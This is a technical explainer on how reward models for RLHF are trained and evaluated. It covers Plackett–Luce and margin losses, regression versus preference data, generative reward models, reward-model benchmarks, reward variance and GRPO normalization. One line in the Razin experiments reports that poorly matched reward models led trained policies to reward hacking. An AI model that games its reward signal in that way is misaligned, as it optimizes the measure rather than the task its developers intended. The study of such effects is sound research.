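Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine completions at once to collect comparisons faster. Nine completions give 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each completion in a set of nine appeared in eight pairs and so contributed to eight separate updates.

They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. The network then scores each completion once and reuses that score in every pair that includes it, which also saves computation. Averaging stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with six. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

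Averaging still treats the pairs as separate judgments. Six independent choices among four answers could turn out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those correspond to a ranking. The others contain a contradiction, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a labeler putting four answers in order cannot produce. The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by describing the whole ranking at once. It assumes that the labeler picks the best answer, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For K answers in ranked order,

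$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With the scores from the example, A has a 0.237 chance of being picked first from all four. B then has a 0.844 chance against C and D, and C has a 0.731 chance against D. The product is 0.146, so the model assigns this ranking a probability of about 15 percent. Swapping A and B raises the probability to about 31 percent. The loss for the original ranking is the negative logarithm of its probability, 1.92. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

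*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting a ranking into pairs loses its joint structure. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared a loss on the split pairs with a loss on the whole ranking. If people rank according to Plackett–Luce, repeatedly picking the best remaining answer, both methods approach the true scores as data accumulate, but the whole-ranking estimates vary less for the same number of rankings. The proof also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if developers trained only the scalar head. If labelers are careful about the top answer and careless about the rest, the whole-ranking loss isn't guaranteed to keep its advantage. It has had some practical use, notably in the Starling chatbots of 2024.

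### Using the strength of a preference

The standard loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. One way to distinguish them is to subtract a margin m from the score difference, as Meta's researchers did for Llama 2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-m).$$

If an annotator rated the chosen answer 5 and the rejected one 2, developers might set the margin m to 3. A score difference of 1 would then give a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.31 without the margin, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

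For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues put the strength outside the logarithm instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

With strengths of 1, 2 and 3, multiplying each pair's loss by its strength has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the dataset. Strong preferences get more influence, but the scores don't have to differ by any particular amount.

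Both methods need annotators to put a number on their preference, and the two companies that labeled HelpSteer3 appeared to use such a scale differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the score difference between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. The training program treats that margin as a fixed number, because otherwise the network could reduce the loss by reversing its scores for C and D.

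The team tested this on UltraFeedback with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. When they matched every preference with the same number of weaker ones, the trained model identified the preferred completion about eight percentage points more often than the best alternative did. When they matched preferences at random, strong preferences were more often the stronger member of a match, and the model wrote better answers but identified the preferred completion less often. A model can therefore become worse at writing answers if it gains accuracy on slight preferences at the expense of strong ones.

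These results may not carry over to ordinary reward models. Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit score, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), predicted held-out labels less accurately than a reward model trained on the same pairs in the same order.

### Learning from ratings instead

If annotators have rated each answer separately, developers can train the network to predict the rating. This is regression, and the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The scores then have a fixed meaning. In HelpSteer2, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a developer can reasonably discard every answer below 3. By contrast, the HelpSteer2 team's best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

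Earlier comparisons of the two approaches had confused the method with the data, because some datasets had ratings and others had preferences. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and answers. They trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on fewer than 7,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
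| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The best versions of each approach performed about equally well, as a gap of 0.3 points on roughly 3,000 test pairs could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the annotations. The combination did best, probably because ratings and preferences capture partly different things. Extrapolating from the regression model's weights past those of the combined model raised the score to 94.1.

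*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) explains why Bradley–Terry and regression models should often agree. The Bradley–Terry loss changes by no more than the change in the score difference. If a regression model's scores are all within 0.1 of the true scores, its score differences are within 0.2 of the true differences, and its loss on any pair is within 0.2 of the loss from the true scores. This is only useful if the ratings reflect the scores behind people's choices, but HelpSteer2's annotators often preferred one of two equally rated answers.

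When answers are either correct or incorrect, developers need neither ratings nor pairs. They can label each solution and train an outcome reward model to predict the probability that a solution is correct. A process reward model instead learns from labels on individual reasoning steps, so it can detect a bad step in a solution that still reaches the right answer.

### Reward models that write before they judge

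A preference label doesn't show why the labeler chose an answer. If the preferred answer is both longer and more accurate, a network can fit the label by rewarding either length or accuracy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a scalar model tends to learn surface features such as length because it cannot reason about the answer before scoring it. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write, and it produces a critique before giving a verdict or a score. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes models trained for this purpose from general-purpose chatbots that developers prompt to compare two answers.

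Training on written explanations didn't help at first. Wang and colleagues used the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators gave for their preferences to train a model to write an explanation before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same model trained to name the winner immediately scored 90.0, and the scalar models scored higher still. The team suspected that comparing two answers at once is harder than scoring each separately, and cautioned that the explanations were few and had no fixed format.

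Later developers used reinforcement learning to reward critiques that led to the right verdict, so the model no longer had to imitate human explanations. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several of these models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 90.3 on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small errors and resistance to attractive style. A scalar model with 27 billion parameters scored 67.3, though the two were level on RewardBench. The models had different training data and starting points, so this is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer2 comparison, but the critique model's advantage appeared on RM-Bench, where careful reading should matter most.

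Producing a scalar score takes about as much computation as generating one token, whereas writing a critique can require generating hundreds. A generative model that only compares pairs needs even more computation during reinforcement learning, because ranking eight completions by comparing every pair takes 28 judgments. Knockout tournaments, or comparisons with a single reference answer, require fewer judgments but may be less accurate.

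Song and colleagues' solution is a generative model that scores one answer at a time but learns from pairs. For each training pair, it writes G critiques of the chosen answer and G critiques of the rejected one, each ending in a score s. The estimated preference averages the Bradley–Terry probability over all combinations:

$$\hat{P}(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma(s^c_i - s^r_j).$$

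Each critique receives a reward for separating the answers correctly. In a simpler version, the reward for a critique of the chosen answer is the fraction of the rejected answer's scores that are lower than its own. If it gives the chosen answer an 8 and critiques of the rejected answer give 5, 6 and 9, its reward is two-thirds. Reinforcement learning then makes the better critiques in each group more likely. Because each critique scores one answer, scoring eight new completions takes only eight critiques. The resulting models performed an average of 2.8 percent better on three benchmarks than earlier generative models that score single answers, and came close to the best pairwise models.

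### What the fit can recover

All the losses based on Bradley–Terry assume that hidden scores exist. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption and start from the data. For each pair that labelers compare, there is some true probability ω that they prefer y to y′. The researchers prove that the standard loss equals

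$$\mathcal{L} = C + Z\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where C and Z don't depend on the scores, and the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often the data include them. If some set of scores reproduces every true probability, training with enough data finds those probabilities. If not, it finds the closest approximation, and "closest" depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect.

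Scores can reproduce the probabilities when the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come from two independent sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the good source produces it than the bad source does. Pairs made by editing a bad answer into a good one aren't independent. *RM-Distiller* includes such edited pairs, although it uses a different loss.

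Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on two artificial sets of preferences. Scores could reproduce the first set but not the second, though the best-fitting scores were the same for both. With 131,072 comparisons, the networks came close to those scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. More data of the same kind cannot remove all of the error for the second set.

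How quickly the fit improves depends partly on connectivity. Suppose labelers compare A only with B, and C only with D. The data then contain nothing about whether A is better than C, however many labels there are. A neural network may still guess from similarities between the answers, so the researchers define connectivity for any set H of possible score functions:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g\in H}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test answers}}(f-g)}.$$

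The numerator measures how much two score functions disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the answers developers will use the model to score. When λ is near zero, two functions can fit the training comparisons almost equally well and still score those answers very differently. In the simplest case, where each of four answers has its own free score, spreading comparisons evenly over all six pairs gives 3.4 times the connectivity of spreading the same number over only the neighbors in the ranking (A–B, B–C, C–D).

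Zhu and colleagues proved that a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer can remain clearly worse than the best policy, no matter how many comparisons the developers collect. This is because the highest score may belong to a kind of answer that the comparisons barely cover. Lowering the scores of poorly covered answers fixes the problem in their setting.

The difficulty of a pair also matters. Pukdee and colleagues use "margin" to mean the difference between two answers' true scores, not the number that developers add to a margin loss. An estimation error of 0.5 can reverse the order of two answers whose true scores differ by 0.2, but not if they differ by 2. In the artificial experiments, better connectivity raised accuracy only when margins were large enough. Connectivity fell when the rejected answers were extremely easy or extremely hard to tell from the chosen ones.

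In a test on real data, the team trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They trained only a scalar head and left the rest of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unchanged. Two of the datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and SHP, which comes from Reddit users' votes. The team then evaluated all four models on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which a separate reward model had relabeled.

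| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP beat HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF despite having smaller margins, apparently because its comparisons covered the test material better. UltraFeedback beat SHP with larger margins but lower connectivity, though it also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompts. These results mostly fit the theory, but PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite a smaller margin and much lower connectivity. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences from differences in label quality. The true margins are also unknown, so the researchers had to use the margins that the models learned.

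### Cycles and mixed tastes

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. A single score for each answer would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. In the Bradley–Terry model, the three differences around the cycle always add up to zero:

$$\big(r_A-r_B\big)+\big(r_B-r_C\big)+\big(r_C-r_A\big)=0.$$

Matching the data exactly would require three score differences of 0.69, which add up to 2.08. If labelers compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. Its loss is 0.693 per pair, while a model that predicted the true probabilities would reach 0.637. A larger network doesn't help, because the limit comes from giving each answer a single score.

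The model can also fail to fit preferences that don't form a cycle. If 73 percent of people prefer A to B and 73 percent prefer B to C, each score difference is about 1. The difference between A and C is then about 2, so the model predicts that 88 percent prefer A to C. If the real figure is 75 percent, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

A cycle can appear even when every annotator is consistent. For example, three equally large groups of annotators might rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three groups then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooling their labels produces the cycle above, and the reward model gives all three answers the same score even though every annotator has a clear favorite.

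Developers can avoid forcing preferences into single scores by training a network that takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer. The policy then has to be trained on these pairwise predictions instead of a reward. In Nash learning from human feedback, the policy looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose repeatedly replacing an answer with one that people tend to prefer to it. They prove that when preferences are close to what single scores can express, the first step of either method nearly matches ordinary RLHF, with each answer rewarded for how well it does on average against the reference policy's answers. The cyclic part of people's preferences starts to affect the result at the second step.

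These methods keep more of the information in the pairs, but they still combine everyone's preferences. Suppose 70 percent of annotators like short answers and 30 percent like detailed ones. The reward model learns a score difference of 0.85 in favor of short answers, just as it would if every annotator were unsure and chose the short answer 70 percent of the time. If the reference policy writes each kind half the time and β is 0.2, the best policy under the penalized objective writes a detailed answer only about once in 70 attempts, even though 30 percent of annotators prefer detailed answers.

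How much this matters depends on how much the annotators differ. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4 percent of preferences from labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent from those in the group left out. The gap is small, but the researchers hired all the labelers for the same job and screened them with the same test, so preferences among the public probably vary more.

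## How is a reward model tested, and does a good score predict a good policy?

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out of training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Random scores would give 50 percent. The test is quick and takes little compute, but developers use reward models to train a policy or choose among its answers, and a model that ranks a fixed set of answers well can still work poorly for either purpose.

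### Accuracy and calibration

A harder test gives the reward model one correct answer and three wrong ones, and counts a success only if the correct answer gets the highest score. Random scores succeed 25 percent of the time, because each of the four answers is equally likely to come first. This is higher than the 12.5 percent chance of winning three independent coin flips because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct answer, and a high score tends to win all of them. Best-of-four accuracy is closer than pairwise accuracy to best-of-N sampling, where a single overrated answer can be chosen over better ones.

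Neither measure accounts for how far apart the scores are. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two completions' scores gives the probability that people will prefer one to the other, and developers can check that probability against people's actual choices. If a reward model gives the completion it favors an 80 percent chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 pairs, people should prefer that completion in about 800 of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, describes calibration error as the mismatch between predicted and observed preferences.

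Suppose a score difference of 0.8 predicts that 69 percent of people will prefer an answer, and 69 percent do. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged, but the model now predicts 83 percent and is overconfident. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rises from 0.214 to 0.234. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50 percent scores 0.25. Calibration has no chance level like those for accuracy. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, a model that always predicts 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions don't help identify the better answer.

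### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

People disagree about which answer is better, which limits how accurately a reward model can predict their votes, so many test designers prefer answers whose quality they can check. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used public test, consists of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The best models in the HelpSteer2 experiments already scored about 94 percent on it.

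*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. The team wanted new prompts because earlier tests of reward models often reused prompts from tests of finished chatbots. A reward model's score could then appear to predict chatbot performance partly because the two tests shared material. About 70 percent of the new prompts are previously unreleased messages that people wrote to chatbots. The team checked for overlap with 20 common chatbot tests and cut roughly 3,000 candidates to 1,865 prompts. Most of the answers came from a pool of 20 language models.

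Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The last column gives the scores of the model with the highest overall average.

| Domain | Prompts | What the correct answer does | How the team checked it | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then people | 66.3 |
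| Math | 183 | Solves the problem | Majority vote of answers, then people | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses appropriately | Written criteria and people | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on the question | People checked the method used to create off-topic answers | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Matches any of several right answers | People | 81.2 |

Ties tests whether a reward model arbitrarily favors some correct answers over others. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown meet both conditions. If red gets 5.0, green 2.6 and brown 2.0, the order is still correct, but training would favor red over green more strongly than green over brown.

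The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The prompts are harder, but some of the drop comes from the format, since a correct answer now has to outscore three others.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, has the highest score in the published results, 84.1. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that writes its judgments, scored 82.1. The general-purpose chatbots Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, acting as judges, scored 79.5 and 76.5. Gemini did much better than Skywork's model on math (89.8 against 77.6) and much worse on Focus (80.5 against 98.4). Both chatbots date from 2025, and their successors would probably score higher.

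Malik and colleagues also trained many reward models themselves. These models' scores on the old and new tests matched more closely than those of publicly available models, possibly because other developers had tuned theirs to the old test. Eight of the team's 18 best models had made two passes through the data, so stopping after one pass, as is usual, isn't always best.

### When the best answer depends on the user

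RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model favors correct answers. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether it favors the kind of answer the user wants. They took prompts from existing datasets and had language models write four answers to each, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each answer, meant to suit only that answer. In a set explaining armed robbery, for example, the short, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

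The benchmark contains 1,097 such sets. Each tailored prompt also has two paraphrases to check whether a reward model ranks the answers the same way when only the prompt's wording changes.

Of 24 reward models, the best scored 69.97 percent on pairs and 49.27 percent on choosing the best of four. For comparison, three independent judgments that were each right 70 percent of the time would all be right only 34 percent of the time. The model that led on pairs, another 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, had scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2.

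A conventional reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4 percent for the implicit scores of a DPO-trained policy of the same size. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot that rated each answer separately got 43.8 percent. This is below chance, probably because the chatbot often gave both answers the same rating, which counts as a failure.

Some of the errors may be in the benchmark, because language models decided which answer suited each prompt and did much of the checking. The researchers inspected a random 20 percent of the sets by hand. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) takes a similar approach with criteria specific to individual users, and reports that its scores predict results from best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning better than other benchmarks do.

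### Training policies to test the tests

The direct way to test whether a benchmark score predicts a good policy is to train policies with different reward models and compare them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, from five tests of knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following. For each of these prompts, one of four language models wrote 32 answers.

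PPE uses 12 metrics across 12 domains. Seven metrics compare reward models with human votes in seven categories of prompt. The other five measure how well the models pick out correct answers on the five tests, and include the quality of the answer a model chooses from 32 candidates and its accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

To test which metrics predict a good policy, the team had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer was taken from a randomly drawn rank. The team then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's labels and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

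The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model, which implies that it would win about 55 percent of their matchups. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of those four had 340 billion parameters, by far the most in the experiment.

Accuracy on human votes predicted the policies' Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation reached 0.80 when the team gave more weight to the categories in which each reward model was weakest, possibly because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. A reward model's ability to put the 20 chatbots in the right overall order had almost no predictive value, possibly because errors on individual answers matter in training but largely cancel out in an overall ranking. Among these strong reward models, scores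 on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

However, a correlation of 0.77 from only nine reward models has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared dozens of combinations of metrics and domains, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate. They trained each policy with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a policy keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score.

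Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning separately. For best-of-N, a Tulu 3 model wrote 16 answers per prompt, using prompts from seven public tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

For reinforcement learning, the same Tulu 3 model was trained with each of 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model began with an average of 54.1 across nine tests. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but above a fairly low RewardBench 2 score, a better score made little difference. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60.

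Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. Sometimes the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. For example, reward models built on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though both descended from the same Llama base model. Problems also arose when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's starting model, instead of downloading the top model.

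For generative reward models, the reasons behind a verdict also matter. *R-Align* (2026) found that label accuracy alone only weakly predicted how well the resulting policies performed. A score that also required the model's explanation to agree with a good one correlated with policy performance at 0.947 on HelpSteer3 data. A model that picks the right answer for a bad reason may be relying on a pattern that fails on the policy's new answers.

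### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly always picks the best answer in the sample. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. As a result, a policy can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from an inaccurate one, as Razin, Wang and colleagues showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

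PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, which make an answer more likely if its reward is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each answer, and a higher logit makes the answer more probable. Leaving out the KL penalty, the push on an answer's logit is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big),$$

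where r̄(x) is the average reward for the policy's answers to that prompt. If all the likely answers get nearly the same reward, every push is close to zero. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy for the same prompt. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because answers the policy almost never produces have little effect on it.

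Suppose a policy writes a poor, a fair or an excellent answer, each a third of the time. One reward model ranks the three correctly but gives them almost equal scores. Another ranks the poor answer above the fair one but scores the excellent answer far higher than both.

| | True quality | Accurate, flat model | Less accurate, spread-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
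| Fair answer | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Excellent answer | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.167 | 0.00007 | 0.187 |
| Average true quality after one step | 0.555 | 0.501 | 0.547 |

The average true quality starts at 0.5. One training step, in which each logit moves by the push above, raises it by about 0.001 with the flat model and by 0.047 with the spread-out model, roughly 40 times as much. Training directly on true quality raises it most, by 0.055.

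Multiplying the flat model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, but not if the same model gave widely spread scores on other prompts. A multiplier large enough for the flat prompts would then make training unstable on the rest. Multiplying also enlarges the sampling error along with the useful signal, because the algorithm estimates each update from a few sampled answers. When Razin and colleagues scaled up the rewards in preliminary experiments, the trends didn't change.

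Their first theorem gives a minimum training time. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The minimum applies to both the reward model's score and true quality. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out a slow start followed by rapid progress. The proof does this by showing that when the variance is low, the gradient is small and can't grow quickly.

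The second theorem compares two reward models. One ranks every answer correctly but spaces the scores so closely that training takes arbitrarily long. The other ranks almost every pair wrong but gives one good answer a much higher score than all the rest, so a policy that already writes that answer occasionally quickly learns to write it. The third theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. It considers two reward models that give their highest scores to different good answers. Each works well for policies that sometimes write its highest-scoring answer and badly for policies that almost never do.

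The first theorem applies to models that generate text one token at a time, as language models do. The other two assume a separate logit for every answer. All three assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

### Razin and colleagues' experiments

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on UltraFeedback prompts. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward model and labeled the training pairs for five other reward models with it. These five differed in what share of their pairs came from the policy's own answers rather than UltraFeedback's. The researchers made a sixth model by dividing the gold model's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left every ranking unchanged. They put all the models' scores on the same overall scale.

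| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
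| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate models. Early on, training on one of the imperfect models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the gold score stopped improving sooner with the imperfect models and could start to fall. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

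After one epoch of training, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations come from only a handful of reward models, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The researchers deliberately gave one of these models perfect accuracy and low reward variance, and they note that another selection of models could show a different relationship.

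The table also shows why developers should measure accuracy on answers from the policy they plan to train. The model trained on no pairs from the policy had the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five trained models and the lowest accuracy on the policy's answers. Reward models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

In a second experiment, the team trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies and wasn't always the most accurate. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the gold score.

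### Which mistakes matter

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although some do little damage. If a reward model ranks two answers in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's average score, training will usually make both less likely. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that some mistakes even speed up training, because a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers.

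For instance, suppose a policy writes a bad answer 80 percent of the time, a mediocre one 19 percent and an excellent one 1 percent, with true rewards of −1, 0.8 and 1. The average reward is about −0.64. The push on the mediocre answer is 0.27, but the push on the excellent one is only 0.016 because the policy so rarely writes it. Soon the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, and the average reward is close to 0.8. The excellent answer then has little advantage, so progress nearly stops. If a faulty reward model gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the excellent answer would gain, and the policy would reach it sooner.

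The team used this idea to define a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the gold model. The new measure usually predicted gains in the gold score better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative, so even a measure tailored to the policy poorly predicted which reward model would work best.

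### Does rescaling within a group solve the problem?

Razin and colleagues' main experiments used an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with that of another answer to the same prompt, without adjusting for how spread out the rewards are. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is now very widely used, adjusts for this spread. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

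In the three-answer example, rescaling within a group that has one answer of each kind turns the flat model's scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rescaling the true quality values gives the same numbers. Training with the flat model then initially raises true quality about a third faster than training with the spread-out one, so greater accuracy helps. Rescaling would also cancel the factor of 1,000 in Razin and colleagues' artificial model, apart from the effect of a small constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero.

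Variance can also be low because the policy rarely writes the one answer that stands out, as in the third theorem. Rescaling helps much less with this. If the policy writes that answer 1 percent of the time, a group of eight misses it 92 percent of the time. All eight rewards are then equal, so there is nothing to rescale. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates what happens in the opposite case, in which all the answers are correct, if a developer adds artificial failures to the group. With eight correct answers and one artificial failure, each correct answer gets a rescaled reward of 0.33. More failures would make that reward larger, but larger rewards didn't improve performance. All eight real answers still get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing about which is best.

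*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are either 1 or 0, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If GRPO didn't divide by that standard deviation, the update would be proportional to the variance. When the share of correct answers falls from 50 to 1 percent, the typical update shrinks by a factor of about 5 with the division and 25 without it, so the division weakens the effect of low variance in this case but doesn't remove it.

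Rescaling can also enlarge mistakes. A reward model often gives several answers nearly equal scores because it can't distinguish better answers from worse ones. If irrelevant details of wording shifted each of the flat model's scores by about 0.01, the fair answer would outscore the excellent one about 24 percent of the time. Without rescaling, these errors would barely affect the policy, but GRPO makes them as influential as a clear difference in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimated update for a prompt. All else equal, halving the reward variance doubles that bound.

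Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, proved that dividing by the standard deviation can speed up training by adapting the step size to each prompt. In their tests on math problems, though, results for 7-billion-parameter models were statistically indistinguishable with and without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when the rewards were noisy, continuous scores, as a reward model's scores usually are. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

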